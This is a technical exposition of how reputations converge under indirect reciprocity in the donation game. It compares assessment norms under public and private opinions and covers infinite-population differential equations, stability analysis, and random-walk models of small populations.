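# Whether reputations converge in finite and networked populations under indirect reciprocity

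## Reputations, norms and what it means for them to converge

Indirect reciprocity can sustain cooperation among people who seldom meet the same partner twice. A person who helps someone is later helped by somebody else who saw or heard about it. The smallest case needs three people. A donor either helps a recipient or refuses, and an observer forms an opinion of the donor. When the observer later meets the donor, the observer uses that opinion to decide whether to help.

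Most mathematical models of this process assume that opinions settle quickly to one level that does not depend on where they began. In *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity*, Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024) proved this for five common ways of judging people in an infinitely large population. They noted that small populations and particular networks might behave differently, but left that question open. Answering it takes care because "converge" can mean at least four things here.

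### The donation game and the norms

In the donation game, the donor can pay a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b. Helping counts as cooperation (C) and refusing as defection (D). A donor who considers only the present game refuses, to save c, but a population in which everyone helps earns more than one in which nobody does. Under indirect reciprocity, reputation must give donors a reason to help.

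A social norm combines two rules. The assessment rule determines how an observer judges a donor's actions, and so whether the donor is seen as good or bad, with no grades in between. The action rule determines whom a donor helps, based on reputations. The usual action rule is that of the Discriminator, a player who helps those they regard as good and refuses to help those they regard as bad. Some models also include unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, mostly to test how Discriminators fare against them. In models without these other types, every player is a Discriminator.

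Under scoring, the simplest assessment rule, observers judge only the deed, so helping is always good and refusing is always bad. *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* (Uchida and Sasaki, 2013) describes the flaw in this rule, which is a chain reaction. When someone refuses to help a bad person, onlookers regard the refuser as bad, even though they would have refused too. Anyone who then refuses to help the refuser also becomes bad, and so on until nobody has a good reputation. A workable rule must therefore take the recipient into account as well as the deed.

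In the mid-2000s Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched through all the rules that use two reputations and found eight norms that sustain cooperation when everyone shares the same opinions. These are the "leading eight", L1 to L8. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, list what they have in common:

- A good donor who helps a good recipient stays good.
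- Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- A good donor can refuse a bad recipient without harm.
- A bad donor becomes good again by helping a good recipient.

That leaves three cases open, all with a bad recipient: a good donor who helps, a bad donor who helps, and a bad donor who refuses. Two possible verdicts in each case give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms. Six of the eight use the Discriminator's action rule. Under the other two, L1 and L2, a bad donor also helps a bad recipient.

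The table below gives the donor's new reputation under the five norms that Morsky and colleagues studied and two more of the leading eight. "Unchanged" means that the donor keeps their previous reputation.

| Norm | Place in the leading eight | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | none | good | bad | good | bad |
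| Shunning | none | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Simple Standing | L3 | good | bad | good | good |
| Staying | L7 | good | bad | unchanged | unchanged |
| Stern Judging | L6 | good | bad | bad | good |
| L4 | L4 | good | bad | unchanged | good |
| Judging | L8 | good | bad | bad | unchanged |

Scoring and Shunning are not on the list because under both a good donor loses standing by refusing a bad recipient. Most work on finite populations uses Stern Judging, which some papers call the Kandori rule. L4 and Judging each differ from Stern Judging in one case. Under L4 a good donor who helps a bad recipient stays good, and under Judging a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient stays bad.

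The literature also sorts norms by "order", but authors count orders differently, so "first-order norm" can mean Scoring in one paper and Stern Judging in another. Morsky and colleagues call Scoring zeroth order and their other four norms first order. Glynatsi and colleagues start at one. In their scheme, a first-order norm depends only on the deed, a second-order norm also on the recipient's reputation, and a third-order norm on the donor's previous reputation as well. Stern Judging is then second order, while Staying is third order because it can leave an old reputation in place. Uchida and Sasaki count the same way, and class two of the leading eight norms as second order and six as third order.

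Mistakes enter in two places. With probability a, the action error, a donor who means to help fails to do so. With probability e, the assessment error, an observer assigns the opposite of the verdict that the norm prescribes. Morsky and colleagues let both lie anywhere between 0 and 1/2, and they assume that an intended refusal always succeeds. An intended act of help can then pass as help in two ways: the donor helps and the observer judges correctly, or the donor fails and the observer misjudges. The chance of one or the other is

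s = (1 − a)(1 − e) + ae.

With a and e both at 2%, s is about 0.961. A refusal passes as help with probability e.

### One shared opinion or many private ones

Under public assessment, everyone holds the same opinion of each person. In Ohtsuki and Iwasa's model, one randomly chosen observer judges each game and everybody adopts the verdict, even if it is wrong. Only N reputations are then needed to describe a population of N people.

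Under private assessment, each observer judges alone, so N people hold N² opinions, counting their opinions of themselves. The donor acts on their own opinion of the recipient, but the observer judges that act using the observer's opinion of the recipient. When the two opinions differ, a Discriminator who follows the norm exactly appears to the observer to have broken it.

An opinion matrix records what each person thinks of everybody. Its entry σ_ij is +1 if person i regards person j as good and −1 if i regards j as bad. A row holds one person's opinions of everybody, and a column holds everybody's opinions of one person. (The name comes from *Group Formation through Indirect Reciprocity* (Oishi, Shimada and Ito, 2012); earlier papers called it the image matrix.) A game changes only the donor's column, because observers learn only about the donor.

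For Stern Judging without errors the change is a single multiplication, which Bae, Shimada and Baek (2024), in *Exact Cluster Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity in Complete Graphs*, write as

σ′_od = σ_or · σ_dr.

Here o, d and r stand for observer, donor and recipient, and the prime marks the new opinion. A Discriminator helps exactly when σ_dr is +1, so the last factor also represents the donor's action. The observer's new opinion of the donor is good if the two agree about the recipient and bad otherwise.

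Suppose a group consists of Dana, Ravi and Olga. Dana regards Ravi as bad, and all other opinions are good. Dana, the donor, refuses to help Ravi, the recipient. Dana, Ravi and Olga then each update their opinion of Dana.

| Opinion held by | of Dana, before | of Dana, after | of Ravi | of Olga |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Ravi | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Olga | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

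Olga regards Ravi as good and sees Dana refuse him, so her new opinion of Dana is (+1)(−1) = −1. Ravi thinks well of himself, so he reaches the same verdict. Dana has therefore lost the good opinion of both, even though she obeyed the norm. Her opinion of herself is (−1)(−1) = +1. It would also have been positive if she had thought well of Ravi and helped him, because her action matches her opinion of him and the product is a square.

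Dana's new column is Ravi's column with every sign reversed, as happens under Stern Judging whenever a donor refuses to help. If the donor helps, the donor's new column matches the recipient's. Two observers who disagree about the recipient will therefore disagree about the donor after the game, whether or not the donor helps. Under Scoring, all observers see the same act and, errors aside, judge it the same way, so each game removes any earlier disagreement about the donor.

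### Why payoffs have to wait for reputations

Theorists of indirect reciprocity mostly want to know which strategies spread. Strategies spread when they earn more than their rivals. Earnings depend on who gets help, which depends on reputations, and reputations depend in turn on the mix of strategies. Theorists usually handle this circularity by separating two time scales. As *The Other Side of the Coin* (2024) describes it, reputations change on the shorter time scale, and once they are in equilibrium, players update their strategies on the longer one.

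Morsky and colleagues offer two justifications for assuming that reputations settle before strategies change. First, people may play many games in a lifetime, or change strategy only occasionally, which gives reputations time to settle. Second, players can't properly compare what their strategies earn until reputations have settled. This assumption also makes the mathematics tractable.

Whether defectors earn more than Discriminators can depend on the level at which reputations settle. Suppose that b = 3, c = 1, there are no errors, and nearly everyone is a Discriminator under Stern Judging with public assessment, apart from one unconditional defector. Let g be the fraction of people with a good reputation. A Discriminator earns g(b − c) on average over one game as donor and one as recipient. The defector has a good reputation only if the last person they refused had a bad one, which has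 probability 1 − g, so the defector earns (1 − g)b on average. If g is 0.9, the Discriminator earns 1.8 and the defector 0.3. If g is 0.5, they earn 1.0 and 1.5, and they break even at g = 0.6. Players who imitate higher earners would therefore copy the defector if they compared earnings while g was still 0.5, but not if they waited until it had risen to 0.9.

Glynatsi and colleagues need convergence at a different step, where they calculate the value of a good reputation to find out when a norm can resist rivals. This value is the difference in total future earnings between a player who starts out good and one who starts out bad. It approaches a fixed number only because the effect of the starting reputation fades. For Discriminators under a second-order norm, it is exactly b, the benefit of receiving help once.

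The assumption is still common. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) assumes that the stable reputation level is unique and does not depend on where reputations start, and cites the standard analysis for this. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), which deals with games in larger groups, instead allows for several equilibria and uses the stable one with the highest level of good reputations. This is reasonable for finding norms that can sustain cooperation, but it leaves open whether a given population would reach that level.

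### Four questions in one phrase

The claim that reputations converge to a unique equilibrium can mean four different things, and it may be true of a model in one sense but not in another.

In an infinite population, chance averages out, and the fraction of good reputations follows a differential equation. Convergence then means that the equation has one fixed point, a level at which the fraction stops changing, and that every starting fraction leads there. If an equation has two stable fixed points, the starting fraction determines which one the population reaches, and even a single fixed point may attract only nearby starting fractions. Morsky and colleagues prove in this setting that each of their five norms has exactly one stable level.

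A finite population does not follow such a smooth curve. Each game draws a donor and a recipient at random, errors occur at random, and opinions keep changing. The probability of finding the population in each possible configuration can still converge. A set of long-run probabilities that the dynamics leaves unchanged is called a stationary distribution, and the second question is whether there is only one. If errors can overturn any verdict, there is only one, because the population can get from any configuration to any other. Its long-run behaviour then does not depend on where it started, as Glynatsi and colleagues point out for public assessment.

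A unique stationary distribution is a much weaker result than it sounds, because a population can have one and still stay for a long time in whichever configuration it happened to fall into. Similarly, a coin that somebody turns over about once a century, at random moments, shows heads half the time in the long run, whichever side was up at the beginning. Anyone who watched it for a few years would still conclude that it always shows the same side.

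Without errors, a population may stop changing. A configuration that the dynamics never leaves is called an absorbing state. The third question is whether the population freezes into such a state, and whether there is one or many. Dana, Ravi and Olga can freeze into different states under the same norm and from the same opening opinions, depending only on the order of their meetings. If the first draw had made Ravi the donor and Dana the recipient, Ravi would have helped, Dana would have come to regard him as good, and all nine opinions would then have stayed at +1 forever. Instead, Dana refused Ravi. If the next draw makes Olga the donor and Dana the recipient, Olga refuses, Dana comes to regard her as bad, and the three freeze with Dana on one side and Ravi and Olga on the other.

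If there are several absorbing states, a population that starts in one of them stays there, so each has its own stationary distribution and no single distribution is unique. Under Stern Judging with private opinions, errors make the stationary distribution unique again, and they also prevent the population from staying in one state permanently.

If a finite population can reach some absorbing state from every configuration, it will eventually reach one. But a theory in which strategies change once reputations have settled also needs reputations to settle soon enough. *Balanced-imbalanced transitions in indirect reciprocity dynamics on networks* (Oishi, Miyano and colleagues, 2021) studies Stern Judging among people who know only some of the others. Absorbing states always exist in this model, since a population in which everyone likes everyone never changes. However, in random networks of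 more than about 100 people, with neither very few links nor nearly all of them, opinions did not freeze "in a realistic time scale". The simulations ran for up to ten million games. In a population of 100, that is 100,000 turns as donor for each person, more than anyone could expect to play before considering a change of strategy.

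## The infinite-population model and its unique equilibria

Morsky and colleagues model an infinite population in which a few fractions describe everyone's reputation. The population consists of unconditional cooperators (a fraction x), unconditional defectors (y) and Discriminators (z). The values of x, y and z stay fixed while reputations change, and the equations describe how the share of each type with a good reputation evolves.

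### Simple Standing with shared opinions

Take a population of Discriminators under Simple Standing and public assessment. Let g be the fraction with a good reputation, and draw a donor and a recipient at random.

- With probability g, the recipient is good. The donor means to help, and this passes as help with probability s, so this case contributes sg to the chance that the donor comes out good.
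- With probability 1 − g, the recipient is bad and the donor refuses. Simple Standing approves of any treatment of a bad recipient, so only an assessment error can produce a bad verdict. This case contributes (1 − e)(1 − g).

Let P be the sum of the two. The fraction of good reputations rises when a bad donor comes out good, which has probability (1 − g)P. It falls when a good donor comes out bad, which has probability g(1 − P). The difference is P − g, so

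dg/dt = sg + (1 − e)(1 − g) − g.

In one unit of time, each person is the donor once on average. The right-hand side is zero at

g* = (1 − e) / (2 − e − s).

When both error rates are 5%, s is 0.905 and g* is 0.95/1.045, or about 0.91. From any starting value, the distance between g and g* shrinks in proportion to exp(−1.045t). If everyone starts out bad, g comes within 0.01 of g* after about 4.3 turns as donor per person.

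Adding other strategies shifts the equilibrium. An unconditional defector is judged good with probability 1 − e after refusing a bad recipient, but only by mistake, with probability e, after refusing a good one. If defectors make up a fifth of the population and Discriminators the rest, g* drops to 0.78, with 91% of the Discriminators and 25% of the defectors in good standing. The equilibrium level therefore depends on the mix of strategies but not on initial reputations.

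### The other four norms

The same equation holds for Discriminators under public Stern Judging, because the two norms differ only in how they judge a donor who helps a bad recipient, which Discriminators never intend to do. Stern Judging somewhat lowers the standing of unconditional cooperators, since they help bad recipients too.

Under Scoring and Shunning, a Discriminator who refuses to help a bad recipient is judged good only through an error. The equation becomes dg/dt = sg + e(1 − g) − g, and g* is e/(1 − s + e), or 0.34 in the example. The population takes about seven times as long to approach this level as under Simple Standing, because a donor who meets a bad recipient is now nearly always judged bad.

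Staying behaves differently. An observer revises the donor's reputation only if the recipient is good, which happens with probability g, so

dg/dt = g(s − g).

This equation has two equilibria. One is g* = s, about 0.91 in the example. The other is g = 0: if nobody is good, no game ever leads to a new verdict, and everyone stays bad. This second equilibrium is unstable, since any positive fraction of good reputations grows. If 0.1% of people are good at the start, the fraction reaches half its final level after about 7.5 units of time. (In a finite population, chance can eliminate the last good reputation, and the population then stays all bad.)

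For populations with a single strategy, Glynatsi and colleagues give a short argument that covers every norm with two reputations under public assessment. The donor and the recipient are each good with probability g and bad with probability 1 − g, so the chance of each pairing is a product of two such factors, and the rate of change of g is quadratic in g. With assessment errors, this rate is positive at g = 0, where some people become good by mistake, and negative at g = 1. A quadratic can cross zero only once between two such points, so there is one equilibrium and every starting level leads to it. The equation in *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* has the same form, so the argument also supports that paper's assumption of a unique equilibrium. The argument doesn't rule out the all-bad equilibrium in Morsky and colleagues' version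 of Staying, because there an observer who sees a bad recipient makes no assessment and so can't make an error.

### How the stability test works

With three strategies, there are three fractions and three equations. To test whether an equilibrium is stable, one changes each fraction slightly and calculates how each of the three rates of change responds. The nine responses form a table called the Jacobian matrix. The real parts of its eigenvalues are the rates at which small deviations grow or, if negative, shrink, so the equilibrium is stable if all the real parts are negative.

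For every public norm except Staying, Morsky and colleagues find two eigenvalues of −1 and a third, also negative, that depends on the norm, the errors and the mix of strategies. Under Simple Standing, the third eigenvalue is −1.045 for the population of Discriminators above.

This test generally covers only small deviations, but the four systems are linear, so large deviations shrink at the same rates as small ones and reputations converge from every starting point. Under Staying, the total g follows dg/dt = g(K − g), where K = s(1 − y) + ey. This is the logistic equation, so g converges to K from every positive starting value, and the reputations of the separate types then converge too. For public assessment, convergence is therefore global, except from the all-bad starting point under Staying.

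*Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) also uses a linear model. It divides a population into two groups, each with its own reputation level, and the two levels obey linear equations. An equilibrium is stable if the Jacobian has a negative trace and a positive determinant, and both conditions hold under one added assumption. Because the equations are linear, each group's reputation then converges to a single level whatever the initial levels, as long as the combination of strategies is fixed.

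### Why private opinions need a second variable

Under private assessment, g is the chance that a randomly chosen observer regards a randomly chosen person as good. Knowing g isn't enough to predict the next verdict, because the donor acts on their own opinion of the recipient and the observer, who may hold a different opinion, judges the donor by that one. Suppose g is 0.9. If everyone agrees about who the bad 10% are, the donor and the observer always see the recipient alike. If they form their opinions independently, they disagree in 18% of games.

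The missing quantity is g₂, the chance that two observers both regard the same person as good. It fixes how often each combination of opinions occurs:

| Donor's opinion of recipient | Observer's opinion of recipient | Frequency | Chance of a good verdict, Simple Standing | Chance of a good verdict, Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | g₂ | s | s |
| bad | good | g − g₂ | e | e |
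| good | bad | g − g₂ | 1 − e | 1 − s |
| bad | bad | 1 − 2g + g₂ | 1 − e | 1 − e |

In the second row, the donor refuses somebody whom the observer likes, and only an error saves the donor's reputation. In the third, the donor means to help somebody whom the observer dislikes. Simple Standing forgives this, but Stern Judging doesn't. Multiplying each frequency by its chance and adding up gives P. For Simple Standing the equation is then

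dg/dt = sg₂ + e(g − g₂) + (1 − e)(1 − g) − g.

With public assessment g₂ equals g, and the earlier equation returns.

The pair variable needs an equation of its own. Morsky and colleagues take their rates from a 2018 model by Isamu Okada, Tatsuya Sasaki and Yutaka Nakai, who called their assumption "solitary observation": one observer watches a game and revises an opinion while everyone else's opinions stay as they were. After the revision, the chance that the observer regards the donor as good is P, and the chance that some other person does is still g. For a population of Discriminators, this gives

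dg₂/dt = Pg − g₂.

At equilibrium, P equals g, so g₂ equals g² and two people's opinions of the same Discriminator are statistically independent. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024) assumes this independence in its model of private assessment, treating each person's view of another as a separate random draw.

Under Stern Judging, substituting g² for g₂ leaves

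(1 − 2g)(1 − e − (s − e)g) = 0.

One solution is g = 1/2. The other, (1 − e)/(s − e), is greater than 1, so it can't be a fraction of the population. At g = 1/2, the observer is equally likely to consider the recipient good or bad, whatever the donor thinks. Stern Judging requires donors to help good recipients and refuse bad ones, so any action is equally likely to be judged good or bad, and every strategy has the same reputation. Defectors then earn the most, because they receive as much help as anyone and give none.

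The next table gives the equilibria for a population of Discriminators with both errors at 5%.

| Norm | Public g* | Private g* | Condition for the private equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 0.34 | 0.34 | g = e/(1 − s + e) |
| Shunning | 0.34 | 0.05 | (s − e)g² − g + e = 0 |
| Simple Standing | 0.91 | 0.76 | (s − e)g² − 2(1 − e)g + 1 − e = 0 |
| Staying | 0.91 | 0.34 | g = e/(1 − s + e) |
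| Stern Judging | 0.91 | 0.50 | g = 1/2 |

Staying still has its unstable all-bad equilibrium under private assessment. The condition for Simple Standing differs from the one Morsky and colleagues print. Their general formula has the denominator 2 − 2e − (s − e), but their equations give 2 − 2e − (s − e)x. With the printed denominator, the example would have no equilibrium.

Simulations of finite populations come close to some of these levels. Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017), in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, simulated 100 people, all Discriminators at first, with both errors at 3%. By the formulas, 94% of Discriminators are in good standing under public assessment with Simple Standing, Staying or Stern Judging, and the simulated cooperation rates were also 94%. In the private simulations, each potential observer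 saw a game with probability 1%, so about one person watched each game, much as in solitary observation. Players could also change strategy, and under private Stern Judging defectors were still in the minority after 100 generations in only 9 of 100 trials, compared with all 100 under public assessment. One would expect this if reputations no longer distinguish defectors from anyone else.

Under Private Simple Standing, cooperation averaged 93% in the simulation trials where it stayed above one half, compared with the 80% that the formula gives for a population of Discriminators at these error rates. Okada and colleagues attribute such high rates to unconditional cooperators, who spread among the Discriminators because they never damage their reputation by refusing someone.

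### Stability with private opinions

With three strategies and private opinions, the model has six variables, of which three are fractions and three are pair probabilities. The eigenvalues are the roots of a degree-six polynomial, which Morsky and colleagues factor. Under Shunning and Simple Standing, three of the eigenvalues are −1 and the other three are the roots of a cubic. Under Stern Judging, two are −1 and the other four are the roots of a quartic.

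Solving these equations is unnecessary, because only the signs of the roots' real parts matter, and the Routh–Hurwitz conditions determine those from the coefficients. The roots of λ³ + c₂λ² + c₁λ + c₀ all have negative real parts if the three coefficients are positive and c₂c₁ is greater than c₀. A quartic requires a longer inequality of the same kind. Morsky and colleagues verify these conditions for every mix of strategies and all error rates between 0 and 1/2. Under Staying, four eigenvalues equal −g* and a quadratic gives the other two.

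For Discriminators alone under private Stern Judging, the calculation is short. The two variables g and g₂ lead to

λ² + (3 − 2e)λ + (2 − e − s) = 0.

A quadratic passes the test if both coefficients are positive. Here they are 2.9 and 1.045, and the roots are about −0.42 and −2.48.

### From local to global convergence

A locally stable equilibrium attracts everything that starts close to it. A system with several variables that starts farther away may cycle forever, even if it has only one equilibrium. The equations for private assessment are nonlinear because they contain products such as Pg, and the Routh–Hurwitz conditions don't rule out such cycles. Morsky and colleagues therefore prove that there is one stable equilibrium under private assessment, but not that every population reaches it.

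For a population of Discriminators, a classical result called Bendixson's criterion closes the gap. The state of the population is a point in a plane with coordinates g and g₂. One adds the rate at which dg/dt changes with g to the rate at which dg₂/dt changes with g₂. If the sum is negative everywhere, any patch of starting points loses area as it moves. A cycle would enclose a patch whose area stayed the same, so there can be no cycle. For private Stern Judging the sum is

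−3 − s + 3e + 2(s − e)g.

It is largest at g = 1, where it equals s + e − 3, so it is always negative. Under Shunning, the sum is −2 + (s − e)g, and under Simple Standing it is −3 + 2e + (s − e)g. Both are negative too. For Staying, one first divides both equations by g, which changes the speed along each path but not the path itself, and again gets a negative sum. A path that stays in a bounded part of the plane and has no cycle to approach must end at an equilibrium, and here there is only one available. (The all-bad state under Staying is no alternative, because g rises whenever it is positive and below e.)

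With several strategies, the model has six dimensions instead of two, and Bendixson's criterion no longer applies. Global convergence can still be shown under two norms. Under Shunning, a higher value of one variable never slows the growth of another, so every path stays between the paths that start with everyone bad and with everyone good, both of which lead to the only equilibrium. Under Staying, the reputations of unconditional cooperators and defectors settle at s and e whatever the Discriminators do. That leaves only the two variables for Discriminators, and a version of the criterion applies again. Neither argument carries over to mixed strategies under Simple Standing or Stern Judging, so only the local result is available there.

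### How long private opinions take

The right-hand side of the pair equation should be twice as large, because either of the two observers may revise an opinion and the equation includes revisions by only one of them. Independent opinions provide a check, since g₂ = g² in that case and so dg₂/dt must equal 2g · dg/dt. The correction doesn't change any equilibrium, but it is needed before the equation can be used to study speed.

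With the corrected rate, opinions that start out independent stay independent. Discriminators under private Stern Judging then follow a single equation,

dg/dt = (1 − 2g)(1 − e − (s − e)g),

whose right-hand side is positive below g = 1/2 and negative above it. Suppose that everyone begins with a good opinion of everyone and that both errors are 5%. The fraction of good opinions falls to 0.6 within about three units of time.

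However, a unit of time is much longer here than under public assessment, because it is the time it takes to revise each opinion once on average. A population of 100 has 10,000 opinions, so if one observer watches each game, a unit lasts 10,000 games. Each person is the donor in 100 of them on average, so the fall to 0.6 takes about 300 turns as donor per person. The number of turns grows in proportion to the population. Having more observers per game would speed up the fall, but people who watch the same game form related opinions, which violates the assumption of independence.

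Under public Simple Standing or Stern Judging, a few games per person are therefore enough for reputations to settle before strategies change. With solitary observation, each person in a large population would have to play a very large number of games.

### Observers who allow for mistakes

Reputations converge less reliably when observers reason about errors. In *Indirect reciprocity with abductive reasoning* (2024), Neel Pandula, Akçay and Morsky model observers who look for the most likely explanation of an unexpected action before judging it. According to Morsky and colleagues, reputations in some cases of that model converge only for certain parameter values. Its equations contain ratios of polynomials, while the terms in the standard model's equations are at most cubic.

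Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*, study observers who know the error rates and the overall fraction of good people. The observers use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that a donor meant well, and regard the donor as good with that probability. They prove that reputations under public assessment converge to a unique stable equilibrium for any given mix of strategies when the norm is Scoring or Shunning. For the other three norms, they show convergence for mixtures of Discriminators and defectors. The equilibrium reputation under Stern Judging with private assessment is again 1/2.

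Private Staying is the exception to uniqueness, even in an infinite population. If every player is a Discriminator who reasons this way, any level of good reputations is an equilibrium, and the level the population reaches depends on the path it took. The authors expect a large finite population to behave much like their infinite one except in cases like this, where random events could move it along the continuous set of equilibria.

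### What the proof leaves open

The proof for the standard model requires both error rates to be positive. Without errors, s is 1 and e is 0, and the equation for Discriminators under public Scoring or Shunning reduces to dg/dt = 0, so every value of g is an equilibrium. Under private Stern Judging with independent opinions, the equation becomes dg/dt = (1 − 2g)(1 − g), which has a second equilibrium at g = 1. This equilibrium is unstable, so if all opinions in an infinite population were good and a small fraction turned bad, g would fall to 1/2.

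Continuous time is a milder assumption, at least for public assessment. If everybody instead receives a new reputation at once in each round, a population of Discriminators under Simple Standing or Stern Judging moves from g to sg + (1 − e)(1 − g). Each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by s + e − 1, which is −0.045 in the example, so the population overshoots slightly and settles even faster than in continuous time.

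A description by pairs leaves out most of the opinion matrix. Two populations can have the same g and g₂ even if one is split into two hostile camps and the other has no camps. *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* keeps more detail by tracking each person's "goodness", the proportion of the population that regards them as good. It derives an equation for how the distribution of goodness changes, again assuming a large population, and approximates the distribution by a mixture of bell curves. The distribution shows whether some people are widely liked and others widely disliked, but not which people agree with each other.

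Morsky and colleagues name several cases in which convergence might fail. In unpublished research they cite, third-order norms, which also use the donor's previous reputation, can produce two stable levels, and reputations may not converge if observers watch a donor several times before judging. They also discuss finite populations, "whether well-mixed or on a network", and write that small populations might not converge to unique equilibria and that some network configurations might impede convergence. They give no example of either and suggest no mechanism.

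## Small populations with one shared reputation per person

Under public assessment, a game can change only the donor's reputation, so the number of good people, k, changes by at most one per game. If all N people are Discriminators, the current value of k determines the probability of every later value, so k follows a random walk on the integers from 0 to N. This walk can be solved exactly to check whether small populations fail to converge, as Morsky and colleagues thought they might.

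### Ten people under Stern Judging

Draw a donor at random, and then a recipient from the other N − 1 people. For k to rise, the donor must be bad, which has probability (N − k)/N, and must come out of the game good. Of the possible recipients, k are then good and N − k − 1 are bad. A donor comes out good with probability s after meeting a good recipient and 1 − e after meeting a bad one. The probability that k rises by one is therefore

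U_k = (N − k)/N · [ks + (N − k − 1)(1 − e)]/(N − 1).

For k to fall, a good donor must come out bad. There are then k − 1 good recipients and N − k bad ones, so the probability is

D_k = k/N · [(k − 1)(1 − s) + (N − k)e]/(N − 1).

Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2016), in *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies*, use formulas of this kind, extended to populations with two strategies.

In the long run, the walk steps up from k to k + 1 as often as it steps back down, since it can't take the same step up twice without coming down in between. If π_k is the long-run probability of having k good people, then

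π_k U_k = π_(k+1) D_(k+1).

One can give π_0 any positive value, work out the others in turn, and scale them all to add up to 1. With ten people and both error rates at 5%, nine people are good 40% of the time, all ten 38%, and eight 18%. Fewer than seven are good less than 1% of the time.

The average is 9.09 good people, or a share of 0.909, which is also the equilibrium of the infinite population. The agreement is exact for every N. Under Stern Judging, a donor's previous reputation doesn't affect the verdict, and a randomly drawn recipient is good with probability k/N. The average change in k per game is therefore the same linear expression as in the infinite model, and it averages to zero only if the mean share is (1 − e)/(2 − e − s). (The random walk also settles a discrepancy in Morsky and colleagues' paper. Their printed equation for Discriminators under public Stern Judging would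 give an equilibrium of 1/2, but their equilibrium formula gives 0.909.)

The share of good people varies more in smaller populations. Its standard deviation is 0.089 with ten people, 0.028 with 100 and about 0.009 with 1,000, so it shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the population size. Individual reputations never stop changing. In the group of ten, about one game in six still changes somebody's reputation in the long run.

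The effect of the starting reputations fades quickly. Each game multiplies the distance between the expected share of good reputations and 0.909 by 1 − (2 − e − s)/N, which is 0.8955 for ten people. If everyone starts out bad, the expected share comes within 0.01 of its final value after 41 games, or about four turns as donor per person. The infinite population takes nearly the same number of turns per person.

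### Why errors leave only one stationary distribution

If both error rates are positive, every step up or down between neighbouring values of k has a positive probability, so the walk can reach any value from any other. Suppose two such populations play independently, one starting all good and the other all bad. In every long stretch of games there is some chance that both will have the same number of good people at the same moment. Sooner or later this happens, and from then on any future value of k is as likely in one population as in the other. Long-run probabilities therefore don't depend on the start, and there is only one stationary distribution. Glynatsi and colleagues call such dynamics ergodic.

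Errors are sufficient for this but not always necessary. Under Stern Judging without errors, people become good whenever they act as donor, and no one ever becomes bad. Reputations stop changing once everyone who started out bad has been a donor. In a group of ten that starts all bad, this takes 29 games on average. The only stationary distribution therefore puts all its weight on the state in which everyone is good.

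Scoring and Shunning are different. If there are no errors, a Discriminator who meets a good recipient helps and becomes good, and one who meets a bad recipient refuses and becomes bad. The donor thus takes over the recipient's reputation, and k is equally likely to rise or fall:

U_k = D_k = k(N − k)/[N(N − 1)].

A fair walk of this kind eventually reaches a state where everyone is good or everyone is bad, and stays there. The chance that everyone ends up good is k/N, the initial share of good people. Starting from five good people out of ten, the walk takes 58 games on average to reach one of these states. In an infinite population, the share would stay at one half. Reputations in the small group settle, but two groups with the same norm and the same initial share of good people can settle at opposite extremes.

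### Rare errors can make a small group less predictable

Errors make the stationary distribution under Scoring and Shunning unique again, but most of its probability may lie far from its mean. The table gives the share of time that different numbers of people have good reputations in a group of ten Discriminators.

| Norm and error rates | Nobody good | 1–3 good | 4–6 good | 7–9 good | All good | Mean |
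|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging or Simple Standing, 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 61.6% | 37.7% | 9.09 |
| Scoring or Shunning, 5% | 25.4% | 32.2% | 20.7% | 16.7% | 5.0% | 3.45 |
| Scoring or Shunning, 1% | 52.6% | 11.0% | 6.3% | 9.3% | 20.9% | 3.36 |

All three means equal the infinite-population values. But under Scoring with 1% errors, the group spends almost three quarters of its time with everyone good or everyone bad, and little time near its mean of 3.36. When everyone is bad, a first good reputation appears by mistake about once in 100 games and usually disappears before it spreads. When everyone is good, a first bad reputation appears about once in 50 games.

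The two extremes come from the random copying of reputations, which moves a small population to one end or the other before errors can pull it back. They are not separate equilibria, because the infinite population has only one stable level under these norms. The share varies less in a larger population, but it stays near the mean only when the population is very large. With an error rate of 1%, its standard deviation is still 0.24 with 100 people, and 0.085 with 1,000.

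Small populations can therefore behave quite differently from the infinite model even though their long-run probabilities converge. The difference is greatest under Scoring and Shunning when errors are rare. Under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, where a donor who refuses a bad recipient becomes good, even a group of ten stays close to the infinite-population level.

### What the limit theorems guarantee

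Mathematicians have general results on how random processes in finite populations approach differential equations. *Solutions of ordinary differential equations as limits of pure jump markov processes* (Kurtz, 1970) studied the conditions for such a limit, and *Fluid Limits of Pure Jump Markov Processes* (Darling, 2002) gives a simpler version for practical use. *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games* (Benaïm and Weibull, 2003) derives explicit probabilities for populations in which one randomly drawn player at a time can change strategy. The same mathematics applies when donors change reputation.

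Their result for a fixed period concerns the chance that the random process ever strays from the solution of the differential equation by more than a distance δ before time T. For large N, this chance is at most

2m · exp(−δ²cN),

where m is the number of independent population shares, here one. The positive number c doesn't depend on N but shrinks as the period gets longer. The bound therefore falls exponentially with population size. It says nothing useful about small groups, however. For 100 people under Stern Judging, a deviation of 0.1 and a period of one turn as donor per person, it is greater than 1.

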